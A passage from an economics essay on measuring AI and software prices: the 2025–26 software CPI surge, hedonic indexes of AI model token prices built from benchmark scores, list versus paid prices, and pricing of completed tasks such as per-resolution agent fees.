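When software was sold in boxes, discounts on old versions gave the matched-model index a rough quality adjustment. With subscriptions, there is usually no old version to discount, and BLS makes no explicit quality adjustment for software, so any fee increase that accompanies new features counts entirely as inflation.

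Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman*, lists several such increases. Microsoft raised the monthly price of its personal Microsoft 365 plan by 30 percent in January 2025, Adobe raised the price of a photography plan by 50 percent soon afterwards, and Intuit raised the price of its QuickBooks accounting software by 45 percent in August 2025. These are good examples of the problem, but they don't explain the surge well because all three came before November 2025. Flash drive prices fit the timing of the surge better.

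Barbarino and colleagues add that suppliers may raise a flat fee because subscribers are using AI features more, in which case the index records extra quantity as a higher price. If a subscriber paying $10 a month goes from 100 requests a month to 200 and the fee rises to $13, the cost per request falls 35 percent. But if the old plan already allowed 200 requests, the subscriber could have had them for $10, and the extra $3 is a real price increase. The argument holds only when the higher fee buys a larger allowance or better answers.

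### Reproducing the quality adjustment

To estimate how much software improved, Barbarino and colleagues compare successive AI models from three developers: OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. They collect 117 comparisons on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) in fields such as coding, mathematics, law and medicine. The average improvement is 39.4 percent.

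They then assume that a quarter of this gain passes through to the quality of consumer software:

1. A quarter of 39.4 percent is 9.85 percent over four months.
2. Annualised, that is 1.0985³ − 1, or 32.6 percent.
3. The quality-adjusted change in software prices is 1.743/1.326 − 1, or 31.5 percent.
4. Multiplying by software's weight of 0.7 gives 22 percent for the category.

The last step repeats the weighting error, so the figure for software alone, 31.5 percent, is better. The table extends the calculation to other pass-through rates. The paper reports only the results for pass-through rates of 25 and 50 percent, and the 52 percent figure without quality adjustment.

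| Pass-through | Annualised quality gain | Category, authors' method | Software alone | Contribution of software alone to core PCE inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | +52% | +74% | +0.67 points |
| 10% | 12% | +39% | +55% | +0.53 points |
| 25% | 33% | +22% | +31% | +0.33 points |
| 50% | 72% | +1% | +2% | +0.02 points |
| 100% | 171% | −25% | −36% | −0.53 points |

At half pass-through, the price rise almost disappears, because half of 39.4 percent is 19.7 percent and software prices rose by about 20 percent over the same four months. The data give no basis for choosing a quarter over a half or a tenth, and the choice changes core inflation by up to half a percentage point.

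The paper also estimates that core PCE inflation would have been 3.65 percent instead of 4.38 if the index had kept falling at its old rate of 5.3 percent a year. It calls the difference an upper bound on the measurement error, since the calculation assumes that none of the increase in the index was real. The bound isn't strict, because with a pass-through above about 57 percent, quality-adjusted prices would have fallen faster than the old trend.

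### Is a better benchmark score a better product?

The 39.4 percent figure depends on how one expresses an improvement. Suppose a new model raises the score on a hard benchmark from 5 to 10 percent and on an easy one from 80 to 84 percent. The gains are 100 and 5 percent, which average 52.5 percent. But the average score rises only from 42.5 to 47 percent, a gain of 11 percent. Failure rates fall by 5 and 20 percent, an average of 13 percent. Averaging percentage gains in scores gives the most weight to the benchmarks on which the old model scored lowest.

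The estimate also depends on the choice of developer. The average gain was 56.5 percent for the GPT models, 38.3 percent for Claude and 25.3 percent for Gemini. With the same 25 percent pass-through, software prices would have risen 17 percent using the GPT figure and 45 percent using the Gemini figure.

None of these percentages measures value to a buyer. A household that keeps its budget in a spreadsheet gains little when the built-in assistant solves more graduate-level mathematics problems. It might gain a lot if the assistant became reliable enough to sort bank transactions without mistakes, but an average across 117 benchmarks can't distinguish these cases. Barbarino and colleagues accept that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy and probably overstate the improvement in consumer software, so they use only a quarter of the gain.

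A pass-through rate of a quarter looks high for a category that includes video games and many programs that barely use AI. The rate is roughly the product of three numbers: the share of spending on software with AI features, the share of that software's value that comes from AI, and the percentage rise in the value of AI for each percent gained on benchmarks. With invented values of a half, a fifth and a half, the pass-through rate would be 5 percent, and software prices would still have risen 64 percent. Consumer products may also have been running older or cheaper models than the ones in the comparison.

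The index probably overstated inflation, because software improved and BLS made no allowance for the improvement. The estimate that measurement error accounts for "a quarter to well over a half" of the category's contribution is much less certain. The lower figure comes from the weighting error and the higher one from an assumed pass-through.

### Other estimates and the agencies' response

Abecasis estimated in May 2026 that AI had added about 0.3 points to core PCE inflation and 0.1 points to core CPI inflation over the previous year, according to Lichtenberg. The estimate includes higher prices for electronics as well as software. Abecasis expected a similar effect over the following year, but thought AI would reduce inflation later as productivity gains spread. In a later Goldman estimate reported by the Star-Telegram, Megan Peters put the effect on core PCE inflation at 0.2 points, possibly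 reaching 0.5 by the end of 2026. She expected an average effect of only 0.1 points across Canada, Australia, Europe, the UK and Japan. Memory chips and software subscriptions are sold worldwide, so the unusually large weight of software in the PCE index may explain some of that gap.

Some of the price increases were certainly real. Hoenig (2026), in *AI Buildout Adds to Fed's Inflation Concerns*, reports that producer prices for storage devices rose 32 percent over the year to June, and that Apple raised MacBook and iPad prices by 17 to 25 percent, citing the cost of memory and storage. Prices of video and information processing equipment had been falling by 6.5 percent a year before the pandemic but were up 12.2 percent in July 2026. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis attributed the change more to AI demand than to tariffs, according to The News International's *AI hardware demand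 adds 0.4% to US inflation* (2026). But the national accounts include consumer software in this equipment category, so the 12.2 percent probably contains some of the same measurement error.

BEA announced a new composite index for the category a month after the Federal Reserve note. The index, described in *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026), combines the CPI series with producer price indexes for game publishing and for hosting. BEA scheduled the change for September 30, as part of an update covering the first quarter of 2021 through the first quarter of 2026. The same update replaced the CPI for legal services, whose unpublished recent values had become erratic, with a composite of producer prices. The research group Employ America expected BEA's changes to price measurement to lower PCE inflation on balance.

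The new software index accounts for the missing hosting services. It reduces the influence of flash drives but doesn't eliminate it, because the CPI series is still one of the index's components. BEA cited the mix of products as its reason for the change and announced no adjustment for quality. BLS doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the note.

### What the index has done since

The CPI series kept rising until July 2026 and has fallen a little since, according to the monthly changes in the BLS releases for June and July and in BLS's *Consumer Price Index News Release* (2026) for October.

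| Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5.0% | 0.0% | +2.3% | +0.5% | −2.2% | +0.4% | −1.5% |

Together these changes put the index 4.4 percent above its March level in October, and about 25 percent above November 2025. The surge has stopped, but very little of it has reversed. Prices fell 3.3 percent between July and October, faster than the old trend. But if sampling errors are independent from month to month, the standard error of a three-month change is about 2.2 points, so it's too early to conclude that the long decline has resumed.

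BLS has no figure for October 2025, so it couldn't publish a 12-month change for October 2026. In the November release, due on December 10, 2026, BLS will compare prices with the low reading of November 2025. If the index stays at its October level, its 12-month increase will be about 25 percent, higher than the 21.2 percent in July, even though software and accessories have become cheaper since July.

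## Building a price index for AI models from benchmark scores

Barbarino and colleagues had to assume how much a better benchmark score was worth to software buyers, but economists can estimate how much it is worth to buyers of access to AI models. Developers publish a price per token for hundreds of models, and testers publish benchmark scores for many of the same models. These data are enough to build a hedonic index of the price per token at constant capability.

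### Precedents in chips and cloud computing

The closest precedent is a price index for microprocessors. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) recounts how Byrne, Oliner and Sichel built a hedonic index that measured chips' quality by their scores on performance tests. They found that the official matched-model index understated the fall in chip prices once manufacturers stopped cutting the prices of old chips.

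Cloud computing raised the same problem for a service. Byrne, Corrado and Sichel built hedonic indexes for Amazon's computing and database services and a matched-model index for its storage. Coyle and Nguyen had too few observations for a regression, so they divided Amazon's prices by a unit of computing performance. Sawyer and O'Bryan (2023), at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, estimated time-dummy regressions for the cloud services in the producer price index. They measured quality with either a provider's own performance benchmark or the characteristics of its processors, and described the work as exploratory, with methods the bureau might adopt later.

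Dividing price by performance makes sense for hardware because computing work has a natural zero. A server rated two does twice the work of a server rated one, so at the same hourly fee it costs half as much per unit of work. Capability scores for AI models have no natural zero. Whoever built the scale chose where to put zero, so a model that scores 150 isn't twice as capable as one that scores 75. An index maker can still use the differences between scores, but needs market prices to determine what a difference is worth.

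### Turning test results into one capability score

Zhu recovered most of the price data from archived web pages. The data set has 21,024 prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, covering February 2024 to August 2026. Each is a list price per million tokens, a weighted average of three parts input (what the user sends) to one part output (what the model returns). The quality data are 4,605 scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks. Only 500 models have both a usable price and a capability estimate, so most of the listed models don't affect the hedonic index.

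No benchmark covers every model, and a benchmark stops being useful once most new models score close to 100 percent. Zhu therefore combines the benchmarks with a response model, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams:

logit(s) = a × (θ − d) + ε

Here s is the share of available points that an AI model earned, and logit(s) means ln(s/(1 − s)). The model's capability is θ, the benchmark's difficulty is d, and a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The last term, ε, is random error.

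To fix the scale, Zhu sets a to 1 and d to 0 for GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions. If we ignore the error term, a model that scores 80 percent on it has a capability of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. On a benchmark with a = 2 and d = 0.5, the same model should score about 85 percent. Zhu estimates θ, a and d by finding the values that best fit all the scores together.

Ten benchmarks, called anchors, connect the older AI models to the newer ones. To qualify, a benchmark needed at least ten scores on each side of July 1, 2024, and it still had to separate the newer models from one another. Zhu estimates the anchors' difficulty first and holds it fixed while fitting everything else. This stops a new benchmark with few scores from distorting the scale, but a fault in an anchor then affects every capability estimate.

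### From capability to a price index

The index comes from a time-dummy regression with capability as its only characteristic:

ln p = α + βθ + δₜ + e

The price gradient β measures how much the log price rises with capability, and δₜ again tracks the quality-adjusted log price. Because the regression estimates β, the scale's arbitrary zero and unit don't affect δₜ. Adding 100 to every θ changes only α, and doubling every θ only halves β.

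Zhu uses rolling 13-month windows and keeps only the last month's change from each, so the price of capability can vary over time. A model one standard deviation more capable than another cost about 3.5 times as much in the window ending in February 2025 and 1.9 times as much in the window ending in July 2026.

The regression also splits each monthly change into two parts:

change in δ = change in average ln p − β × change in average θ

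Between January 2025 and July 2026, the average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year. Their average capability rose by 1.46 standard deviations over the 18 months, a gain worth 0.58 a year in log price according to the regression. The quality-adjusted log price therefore changed by 0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51 a year, which is a 40 percent annual fall in price. The 95 percent interval for the annual fall is 0.11 to 0.89 in log price, or 10 to 59 percent.

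Matched-model indexes fell by only 7 percent a year. Over the whole period, the hedonic index fell by just over half and the matched-model indexes by about a tenth. Like chip makers before them, developers priced new models close to the older models that these surpassed, and seldom cut the older models' prices afterwards.

The index weights all models equally because usage data don't cover the whole period. Zhu tested the effect of weighting by usage on 56 models in 2025, using traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to different models. Weighting by tokens increased the estimated fall in quality-adjusted prices from 1.94 to 3.07 log units a year. But even the unweighted figure for these models is nearly four times the headline rate. The test and the headline estimate cover different models and months and use different regressions, so the test mainly shows how much the choice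 of sample matters.

### When the price fell

Three months account for nearly two thirds of the fall, and new models produced almost all of the movement in each. Listings priced in both the current and previous month moved the log index by at most 0.002.

| Month | Change in log index | Main entrants and their share of the change |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | −0.15 | DeepSeek-R1 (34%), o3-mini (13%) |
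| May 2025 | −0.10 | GPT-4.1 nano (66%), GPT-4.1 mini (33%) |
| September 2025 | −0.23 | GPT-5 nano (43%), GPT-5 mini (21%) |

Most of these are small, cheap versions of larger models. The February figure is less reliable than the other two because eight of that month's 15 entrants were older models that had only just appeared in the archive. Starting the index a month later leaves out the February fall and reduces the annual rate from 0.51 to 0.43.

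The index fell by 0.81 in logs between January and December 2025 and then stopped falling. Its changes from January to July 2026 add up to +0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28, so prices may have fallen by as much as 17 percent or risen by as much as 32 percent. The annual rate of decline, 0.51, averages a year of steep falls with seven months of no clear change, so it is a poor forecast.

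Zhu's first version ran to August 2026 and reported a faster fall, of 0.73 a year. It implied that prices dropped by about a third between July and August. But only the August prices came from live web pages instead of archived ones, and 286 of July's 295 listings disappeared in the switch. Among the 203 models with a price in both months, the median change was zero. After seeing the August result, Zhu overrode a rule set in advance and ended the index in July. The evidence for this change is strong and it weakened the headline result, so it is less suspect than most changes of this kind.

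### How errors in capability affect the rate

The regression treats capability as known, although capability is itself an estimate. Zhu compares three ways of handling the estimation error, each with and without six suspect anchors. The results below are annual falls in log price, with 95 percent intervals, so a negative number means a rise.

| Treatment of error | All ten anchors | Without the six suspect anchors |
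|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Best estimate, ignoring error | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

Zhu had decided to use random draws before seeing the results. For each model, the computer draws 20 capability values consistent with its benchmark scores. It then calculates the index 20 times, each time using one value per model. The draws don't depend on prices, so the noise they add to capability flattens its relationship with price. The typical price gradient falls to 0.61 of its value without the draws, so the same gain in capability leads to a smaller quality adjustment and the index falls more slowly.

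Regression calibration moves each estimate towards the average for models that entered in the same month, and moves the least certain estimates furthest. An estimate with the typical standard error of 0.135 keeps about 94 percent of its distance from the average. An estimate with a standard error of 1, for a model with few benchmark scores, keeps 22 percent.

Zhu doesn't claim to know which treatment is correct. The draws are known to be biased towards a slower fall, so the 0.75 from regression calibration seems a better central estimate than 0.51, provided the ten anchors are sound. But without the six suspect anchors, all three treatments give between 0.34 and 0.38, so the choice of benchmarks matters more than the choice of statistical correction.

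### Why suspect benchmarks matter even when the ranking doesn't change

Zhu planned to check whether test questions had leaked into training data by comparing models from before and after each benchmark's publication. The comparison was impossible for seven of the ten anchor benchmarks because nearly every model in the data came after the benchmark.

The fallback test compares scores on each anchor between models of equal overall capability released in different years. Six of the nine anchors that Zhu could test this way showed differences by year. Leaked questions would produce this pattern, but so could other changes between generations, such as a shift in what developers train their models to do. Another reason to check the anchors is that developers reported 40 percent of the anchor scores, compared with 19 percent of the scores on other benchmarks.

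When Zhu rebuilt the scale without the six anchors, the ranking of models barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the old and new scales (1 means an identical order). But the annual fall shrank by 0.40 with regression calibration and by 0.51 with the best estimates. With random draws it shrank by 0.17, which is within the margin of error.

Two capability scales can rank AI models in the same order but imply different price declines. Suppose that last year model A scored 1 on both scales and cost $1, and model B scored 2 on both and cost $2, so the price doubled with each point. This year, model C enters at $2. On the first scale C scores 3, so it would have cost $4 last year, and the quality-adjusted price has fallen 50 percent. On the second it scores 2.5, so it would have cost $2.83, and the price has fallen only 29 percent.

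In Zhu's data, removing the six anchors mainly changes the price gradient. Average capability rises by about as many standard deviations without them as with them, but the typical gradient drops from 1.00 to 0.48. The gap is widest at the beginning. In the window ending in February 2025, the gradient is 1.24 with all the anchors and 0.27 without the six. By July 2026, the figures are 0.63 and 0.49. The disputed benchmarks therefore have the most influence in 2025, when the index fell.

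Zhu's capability scores have a rank correlation of 0.93 with an index from the research group Epoch AI and about 0.70 with users' preferences between models. These correlations can't show which version of the scale is right, because they depend only on the order of the models, and both versions put the models in almost the same order.

The slower rate isn't necessarily correct either. The audit doesn't prove that the six anchors are contaminated or that the other four are clean, and one of the four couldn't be tested. A statistical agency could protect future estimates by commissioning new test questions and keeping them secret, but it couldn't correct the scores from 2024 and 2025, because many of those models are no longer available in their original form. For those years, the estimate should be reported as a range, with prices falling by 0.34 to 0.89 log points a year, or 29 to 59 percent.

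### What goes wrong when a price is divided by a score

Bontadini and colleagues use a simpler method in their preliminary draft of April 2026. For each model released from March 2023 to March 2026, they divide the simple average of the input and output prices by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They express the result relative to GPT-4, which cost $45 per million tokens at its launch, and fit a trend to the logarithms. The unadjusted price falls 24.5 percent a year, with an interval from a 46 percent fall to a 6 percent rise. The quality-adjusted price falls 38.5 percent a year, with an interval from a 14 percent fall to a 56 percent fall.

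Epoch's scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Adding a constant to every score would leave the differences between models unchanged, so the new scale would be equally valid, but it would change the result of the division. The last column shows how far the adjusted price falls between these two models if the price per token stays the same.

| Version of the scale | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | Fall in adjusted price |
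|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 130 | 150 | 13% |
| Minus 100 | 30 | 50 | 40% |
| Plus 100 | 230 | 250 | 8% |

The 38.5 percent figure therefore depends on a choice Epoch made for convenience. Bontadini and colleagues could avoid the problem by using a hedonic regression to estimate how much a point adds to a model's price, though their sample is small.

The adjusted prices in the draft's appendix don't match the scale it describes. Dividing each model's unadjusted index value by its adjusted one gives its score relative to GPT-4. The ratio is 1.35 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which implies that GPT-4 scored about 96, but 1.75 for GPT-5, which implies that GPT-4 scored about 86. According to the draft, scores grew by 8 points a year until April 2024 and by 15 a year afterwards. Counting back from Claude 3.5 Sonnet at those rates gives GPT-4 a score of about 118.

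Repeating the draft's regression with scores that follow those growth rates gives an adjusted fall of about 31 percent a year instead of 38.5. Subtracting 100 from every score first gives about 48 percent. The data have other problems too. The appendix dates GPT-5 to January 2026, although Zhu's data include prices for its smaller versions in September 2025. The appendix also excludes GPT-5.2 Pro as a specialist product but gives GPT-5.4 Pro full weight.

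On a page of links titled *Our AI work*, Haskel (2026), one of the paper's authors, summarises the result as quality-adjusted price falls of 30 percent. As of June 2026, the page listed no later version of the paper.

The draft's 38.5 percent and Zhu's 40 percent come from different periods, models and methods, so their closeness is probably a coincidence and neither figure confirms the other. The declines also have different sources. In logs, the draft's adjusted price falls 0.49 a year, and falling token prices account for 0.28 of that. In Zhu's data the average token price rose, so greater capability accounts for the entire fall in the adjusted price.

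### Why published rates range from 7 percent to 99.9 percent

| Source and measure | Period | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | Jan 2025 – Jul 2026 | 7% |
| Bontadini and colleagues, unadjusted | Mar 2023 – Mar 2026 | 24.5% |
| Bontadini and colleagues, divided by score | Mar 2023 – Mar 2026 | 38.5% |
| Zhu, hedonic index | Jan 2025 – Jul 2026 | 40% (range 29–59%) |
| OECD, quality-adjusted index | Mar 2023 – Jan 2025 | 58% |
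| Epoch AI, cheapest model at a fixed score | Nov 2021 – Feb 2025 | 89–99.9% |

André and colleagues (2025) built the OECD index from the characteristics, prices and providers of AI models. According to Zhu, it fell about 80 percent between March 2023 and January 2025, or 0.88 a year in logs. It includes AI models beyond those that produce text and code, and it weights them by an assumed pattern of demand. It also ends in the month Zhu's index begins, so both indexes could be right.

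Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell. It went through models in order of release, kept each one that reached the score at a lower price than every earlier model that had done so, and fit a trend to the log prices. It repeated this for various scores on six benchmarks. Prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, with a median of 50.

Matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's small model Phi 4 scored higher for $0.12, a fall of about 27-fold a year. Epoch AI reports 40-fold a year because its fitted line starts at $53, above the first price, and ends at $0.08, below the last. Each trend is based on four to nine prices, so the choice between a fitted line and the two end points makes a large difference.

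These rates are much faster than those in the price indexes for several reasons. Each trend starts when the first model reaches the score, which is usually when that level of performance is most expensive. It then follows only the cheapest supplier, while a price index also includes the models that most buyers still use. A small model may match an older one on a single test and still do worse at other work, especially if its developer trained it with that test in mind. Epoch AI acknowledges this risk. It also excludes reasoning models, which generate long chains of intermediate text before they answer and so use many more tokens.

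The estimated rate of price decline also depends on the period. When Epoch AI used only prices from January 2024 onwards, the median rate rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year. Zhu applied a similar method to 2025 and 2026 and found much slower falls. The lowest price fell 37 percent a year (a factor of about 1.6) among models above the median capability of January 2025, and 57 percent a year (a factor of about 2.3) among those above the 75th percentile. But at least seven models had already reached each of Zhu's thresholds, so competition had probably lowered prices at those levels before the measurement began.

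Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorts models by price and finds that input prices halved every 1.10 years for models costing less than $0.50 per million tokens and every 1.55 years for those costing between $0.50 and $5. Above $5 there was almost no trend. These figures are hard to interpret because a model whose price falls from $6 to $4 moves into the middle group instead of lowering prices in the top group. Du also illustrates the middle group with a series that starts with GPT-4 at $30, which is above that group's $5 limit.

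The right figure depends on the question. A company that needs only GPT-4's performance at sorting emails and always switches to the cheapest supplier may see its costs fall as fast as Epoch AI reports. A hedonic index is more suitable for deflating all customers' spending on AI models because it covers the whole range of capability. The choice makes a large difference in practice because much of what businesses spent on tokens in April 2026 went to models whose abilities no cheap competitor had yet matched. Premium models accounted for 55.9 percent of the total that month, up from 5.7 percent in June 2025, according to Ramp's *How much do AI tokens cost businesses?*.

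### List prices and prices paid

All of these studies use list prices, which can be far above what customers pay. Ramp processes payments for thousands of businesses and can observe their bills. In April 2026, these businesses paid an average of $0.62 per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with a list price of $3.00. The true discount is probably larger, because $3.00 appears to be the price of input alone, and output costs several times as much.

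Ramp attributes the gap to caching. If a customer sends the same text repeatedly, such as a long set of instructions, the supplier can store the processed version and charge much less for it. Businesses that reuse the same material get this discount on more than 80 percent of their requests, and those that send new material each time get it on fewer than 20 percent.

Caching can lower the average price per token while the customer's bill rises. Suppose a job needs 10,000 tokens of new input at $3 per million, which costs 3 cents. The customer then switches to an AI agent that also rereads 100,000 stored tokens at $0.30 per million. The bill doubles to 6 cents, but the average price per million tokens falls from $3.00 to $0.55, even though neither token price has changed. The customer may or may not have got a better result.

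A price index measures only changes, so a discount would affect it only if the discount grew or shrank. If caching had reduced the average price paid from the full $3.00 to $0.62 over three years, it would have added 0.53 to the annual fall in log price, about as much as Zhu's headline rate. Nobody has published a long enough series of discounts to check.

The average price that businesses pay has been falling recently. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that it dropped 41 percent between March and September 2026, from $1.15 to $0.68 per million tokens. (Ramp's separate figure of $0.72 for April probably uses a different method, since it would otherwise imply that almost the whole fall took place in a single month.)

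Much of this drop came after the first half of 2026, so it conflicts less with Zhu's flat index for that period than it first appears to. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that between August 1 and early September, the average price fell 38 percent at OpenAI, to $0.48, and 22 percent at Anthropic, to $0.90. If these two companies supply nearly all the tokens and their shares didn't change, the overall average was about $0.95 at the start of August. On that estimate, nearly two thirds of the fall since March, measured in logs, came after Zhu's index ends.

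Ramp's series is a unit value, so it also falls when customers switch to cheaper models. The share of tokens from the most advanced models fell from 53 percent in early August to 45 percent in September. In April, a token from a premium model cost about 1.5 times as much as one from another model, judging by their shares of tokens and spending. If that ratio still held, the shift would have lowered the average price by only about 3 percent. Price cuts probably explain much more of the decline. Roytburg reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent after its launch. Switching between models within each group and greater use of caching may also have contributed.

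The unit value doesn't adjust for capability either. In April, businesses paid $2.31 per million tokens for GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in 2024, and $1.42 for the newer GPT-5.5. A customer who switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 would have lowered the average price and probably got better answers, but the series would show only the lower price.

A better index would separately record the prices customers actually pay for each model's new input, stored input and output tokens. It would hold the quantities of each fixed while measuring price changes, and use a hedonic regression when new models arrive. Ramp and other payment companies already have most of the necessary data. But the index would still measure the price of tokens, and suppliers may not always sell AI by the token. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September that she would like business customers to pay only for completed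 work.

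## Pricing completed tasks and outcomes

A company that needs a contract reviewed wants a review it can rely on, and it compares suppliers by the total cost of getting one. Pricing the completed review comes closer to holding the service constant than pricing a lawyer's hours or an AI model's tokens, because the amount of work done per hour or per token changes with the technology.

### From the price of a token to the cost of a job

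When a language model does the work, the cost of a finished job is

C = (p × T) / s + R

Here p is the price per token, T is the number of tokens per attempt, s is the share of attempts that succeed, and R is the cost of checking and repair per finished job. If 80 percent of attempts succeed and the buyer reruns every failure, a finished job takes 1/0.8, or 1.25, attempts on average, assuming a rerun is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. If the model always fails on one kind of contract, the buyer has to pay a person to do those contracts, and that cost belongs in R.

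Suppose a supplier replaces its contract-review model with an agent that also reads related files and checks its own draft. The price per token halves, but the agent uses five times as many tokens. An employee paid $60 an hour spends eight minutes checking each attempt.

| | Old model | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $5 |
| Tokens per attempt | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Success rate | 80% | 90% |
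| Tokens per finished job | $2.50 | $5.56 |
| Checking per finished job | $10.00 | $8.89 |
| Total cost | $12.50 | $14.44 |

The finished job costs 16 percent more, even though tokens are cheaper and fewer attempts fail. If the supplier still offered the old model at the new token price, the job would cost $11.25. A buyer who chose the agent anyway would presumably be getting a better review, and the statistical agency would have to adjust for that. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the buyer has no choice, and the price has really risen unless the reviews have improved.

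With the old model, checking makes up 80 percent of the job's cost. If the cost of tokens fell thirteenfold and nothing else changed, the finished job would cost $10.19, only 18 percent less. Checking was a source of bias in indexes based on invoices, and here it also limits how much a buyer can gain from cheaper AI.

### What studies of task costs hold constant

Zhu, whose index of token prices fell about 40 percent a year at constant capability, also tried to build an index of prices per completed task. Zhu multiplies each model's list price by the number of output tokens it uses to complete a fixed set of tests, then runs the same kind of hedonic regression. The three versions of this index differ even in the direction of change.

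| Version | Period | Annual change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regression for all months | Apr 2025 – Jul 2026 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| 7-month windows | Sep 2025 – Jul 2026 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
| 13-month windows | Mar 2026 – Jul 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

Every interval includes zero. Zhu mainly blames the token counts, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured only once, in July or August 2026. The index applies each model's count to all earlier months, so it can't capture changes in how many tokens a model uses. The periods are also short. The last version covers four months, and converting a four-month change to an annual rate triples the margin of error in logs. Zhu reported a result per task in the first draft but withdrew it in the current one.

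Two other studies follow the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score, and both find steep declines. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the tokens that each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged for them. They then estimated

ln(cost of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × (performance) + β₂ × (time)

where performance is the logit of the score and β₂ gives the change in cost at constant performance. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, or 80 to 90 percent, on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering. The software estimate is much less certain, because it uses only 21 prices for 19 models.

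These figures cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. When Gundlach and colleagues included all models, the decline was smaller by almost a factor of two. The rate also varied with the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, the test of PhD-level science questions, costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

In *The plunging price of thought*, Emberson and Roodman (2026) searched a wider range of options for the cheapest way to reach a given score, including different reasoning settings and limits on token use. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, the cost of reaching a given score has fallen 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026) summarize the report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. In their example, scoring 75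 percent on GPQA Diamond cost 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new. The decline starts at 66 percent a quarter and slows to 32 percent two years later, perhaps because developers can charge a premium until competitors catch up. The decline can also be uneven: according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), costs on the FrontierMath benchmark changed little from 2025 into 2026 and then dropped sharply in the middle of the year.

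Both studies hold the score constant, and with it the success rate, so dividing by s wouldn't change the rates they report. Their estimates therefore describe the first part of the formula, p × T / s, for a buyer who always finds the cheapest option. They leave out R, although at a score of 75 percent the buyer still has to find out which quarter of the answers are wrong.

Zhu's result doesn't contradict Emberson and Roodman's, because Zhu covers the whole range of models, not just the cheapest at each level of performance. Zhu also has per-task prices for only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman found to be cheapest at some level.

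Buyers who always want the best model have instead faced rising costs. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the most advanced models on these benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and generated more text before answering. An AI budget can therefore grow quickly while the cost of last year's standard of work falls sharply.

Token prices can also mislead in the opposite direction from the contract example. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* compares two models that scored about 27 percent on FrontierMath. o4-mini used 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December. The cost fell by roughly two thirds, which implies that the price per token nearly tripled.

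### Contracts that charge for results

If suppliers charged for each finished job, an index maker could read the price of a job from an invoice. The software company Salesforce has sold its AI agent, Agentforce, at a fixed rate per customer conversation. Bontadini and colleagues consider this promising data because a conversation is a natural unit of output. But a conversation can end without solving the customer's problem, so they would divide the fee by the share of tasks the agent completes alone.

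Salesforce has since introduced a fee of $2 per resolved case for a help agent, with no charge if the customer asks for a human or gives up (TIC's en la Web, *Salesforce cobra 2 dólares por ticket resuelto*, 2026). Dividing this fee by the completion rate would overstate the price per resolved case, since the buyer doesn't pay for failures.

The fee alone still leaves out the cost of cases the agent can't resolve. Suppose a company pays $2 for each case the agent resolves, and its own staff handle the rest at $8 each. If the agent resolves half of all cases, the average cost is $5 a case. If it improves and resolves 70 percent, the average cost falls 24 percent, to $3.80, even though the fee hasn't changed. To measure that fall, a statistical agency needs to know how many cases the agent passes on and what they cost to finish.

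It also needs a definition of "resolved" that the supplier can't loosen. Salesforce counts a case as resolved if it needs no human, so a vague answer that ends the chat might count. If a fifth of the customers with "resolved" cases return with the same problem, the price of a real resolution is $2.50 instead of $2. The agency should therefore count a case as resolved only if the customer doesn't come back within, say, 30 days. It should also price each type of case separately, because an agent that moves from resetting passwords to settling billing disputes provides more for the same $2.

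A more basic difficulty is that the unit of sale keeps changing. By October 2026 Salesforce was selling Agentforce by credits, conversations, users and resolutions, according to Frontier's *Salesforce and monday.com Shift AI Agent Pricing Beyond Seats* (2026). In December, LeMagIT's *Monétisation des agents IA et des serveurs MCP* (2026) reported a further change, under which Salesforce charges credits when more autonomous agents connect to its system in a particular way. Suppose a client moves from $2 per conversation to $2 per resolution when half of its conversations succeed. Its cost per resolution falls from $4 to $2, but an agency that links the two contracts records no price change. If suppliers also release counts of conversations, resolutions and returning customers, the agency could convert every contract to the same unit, and the contracts can become good index data.

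### Tests based on paid work

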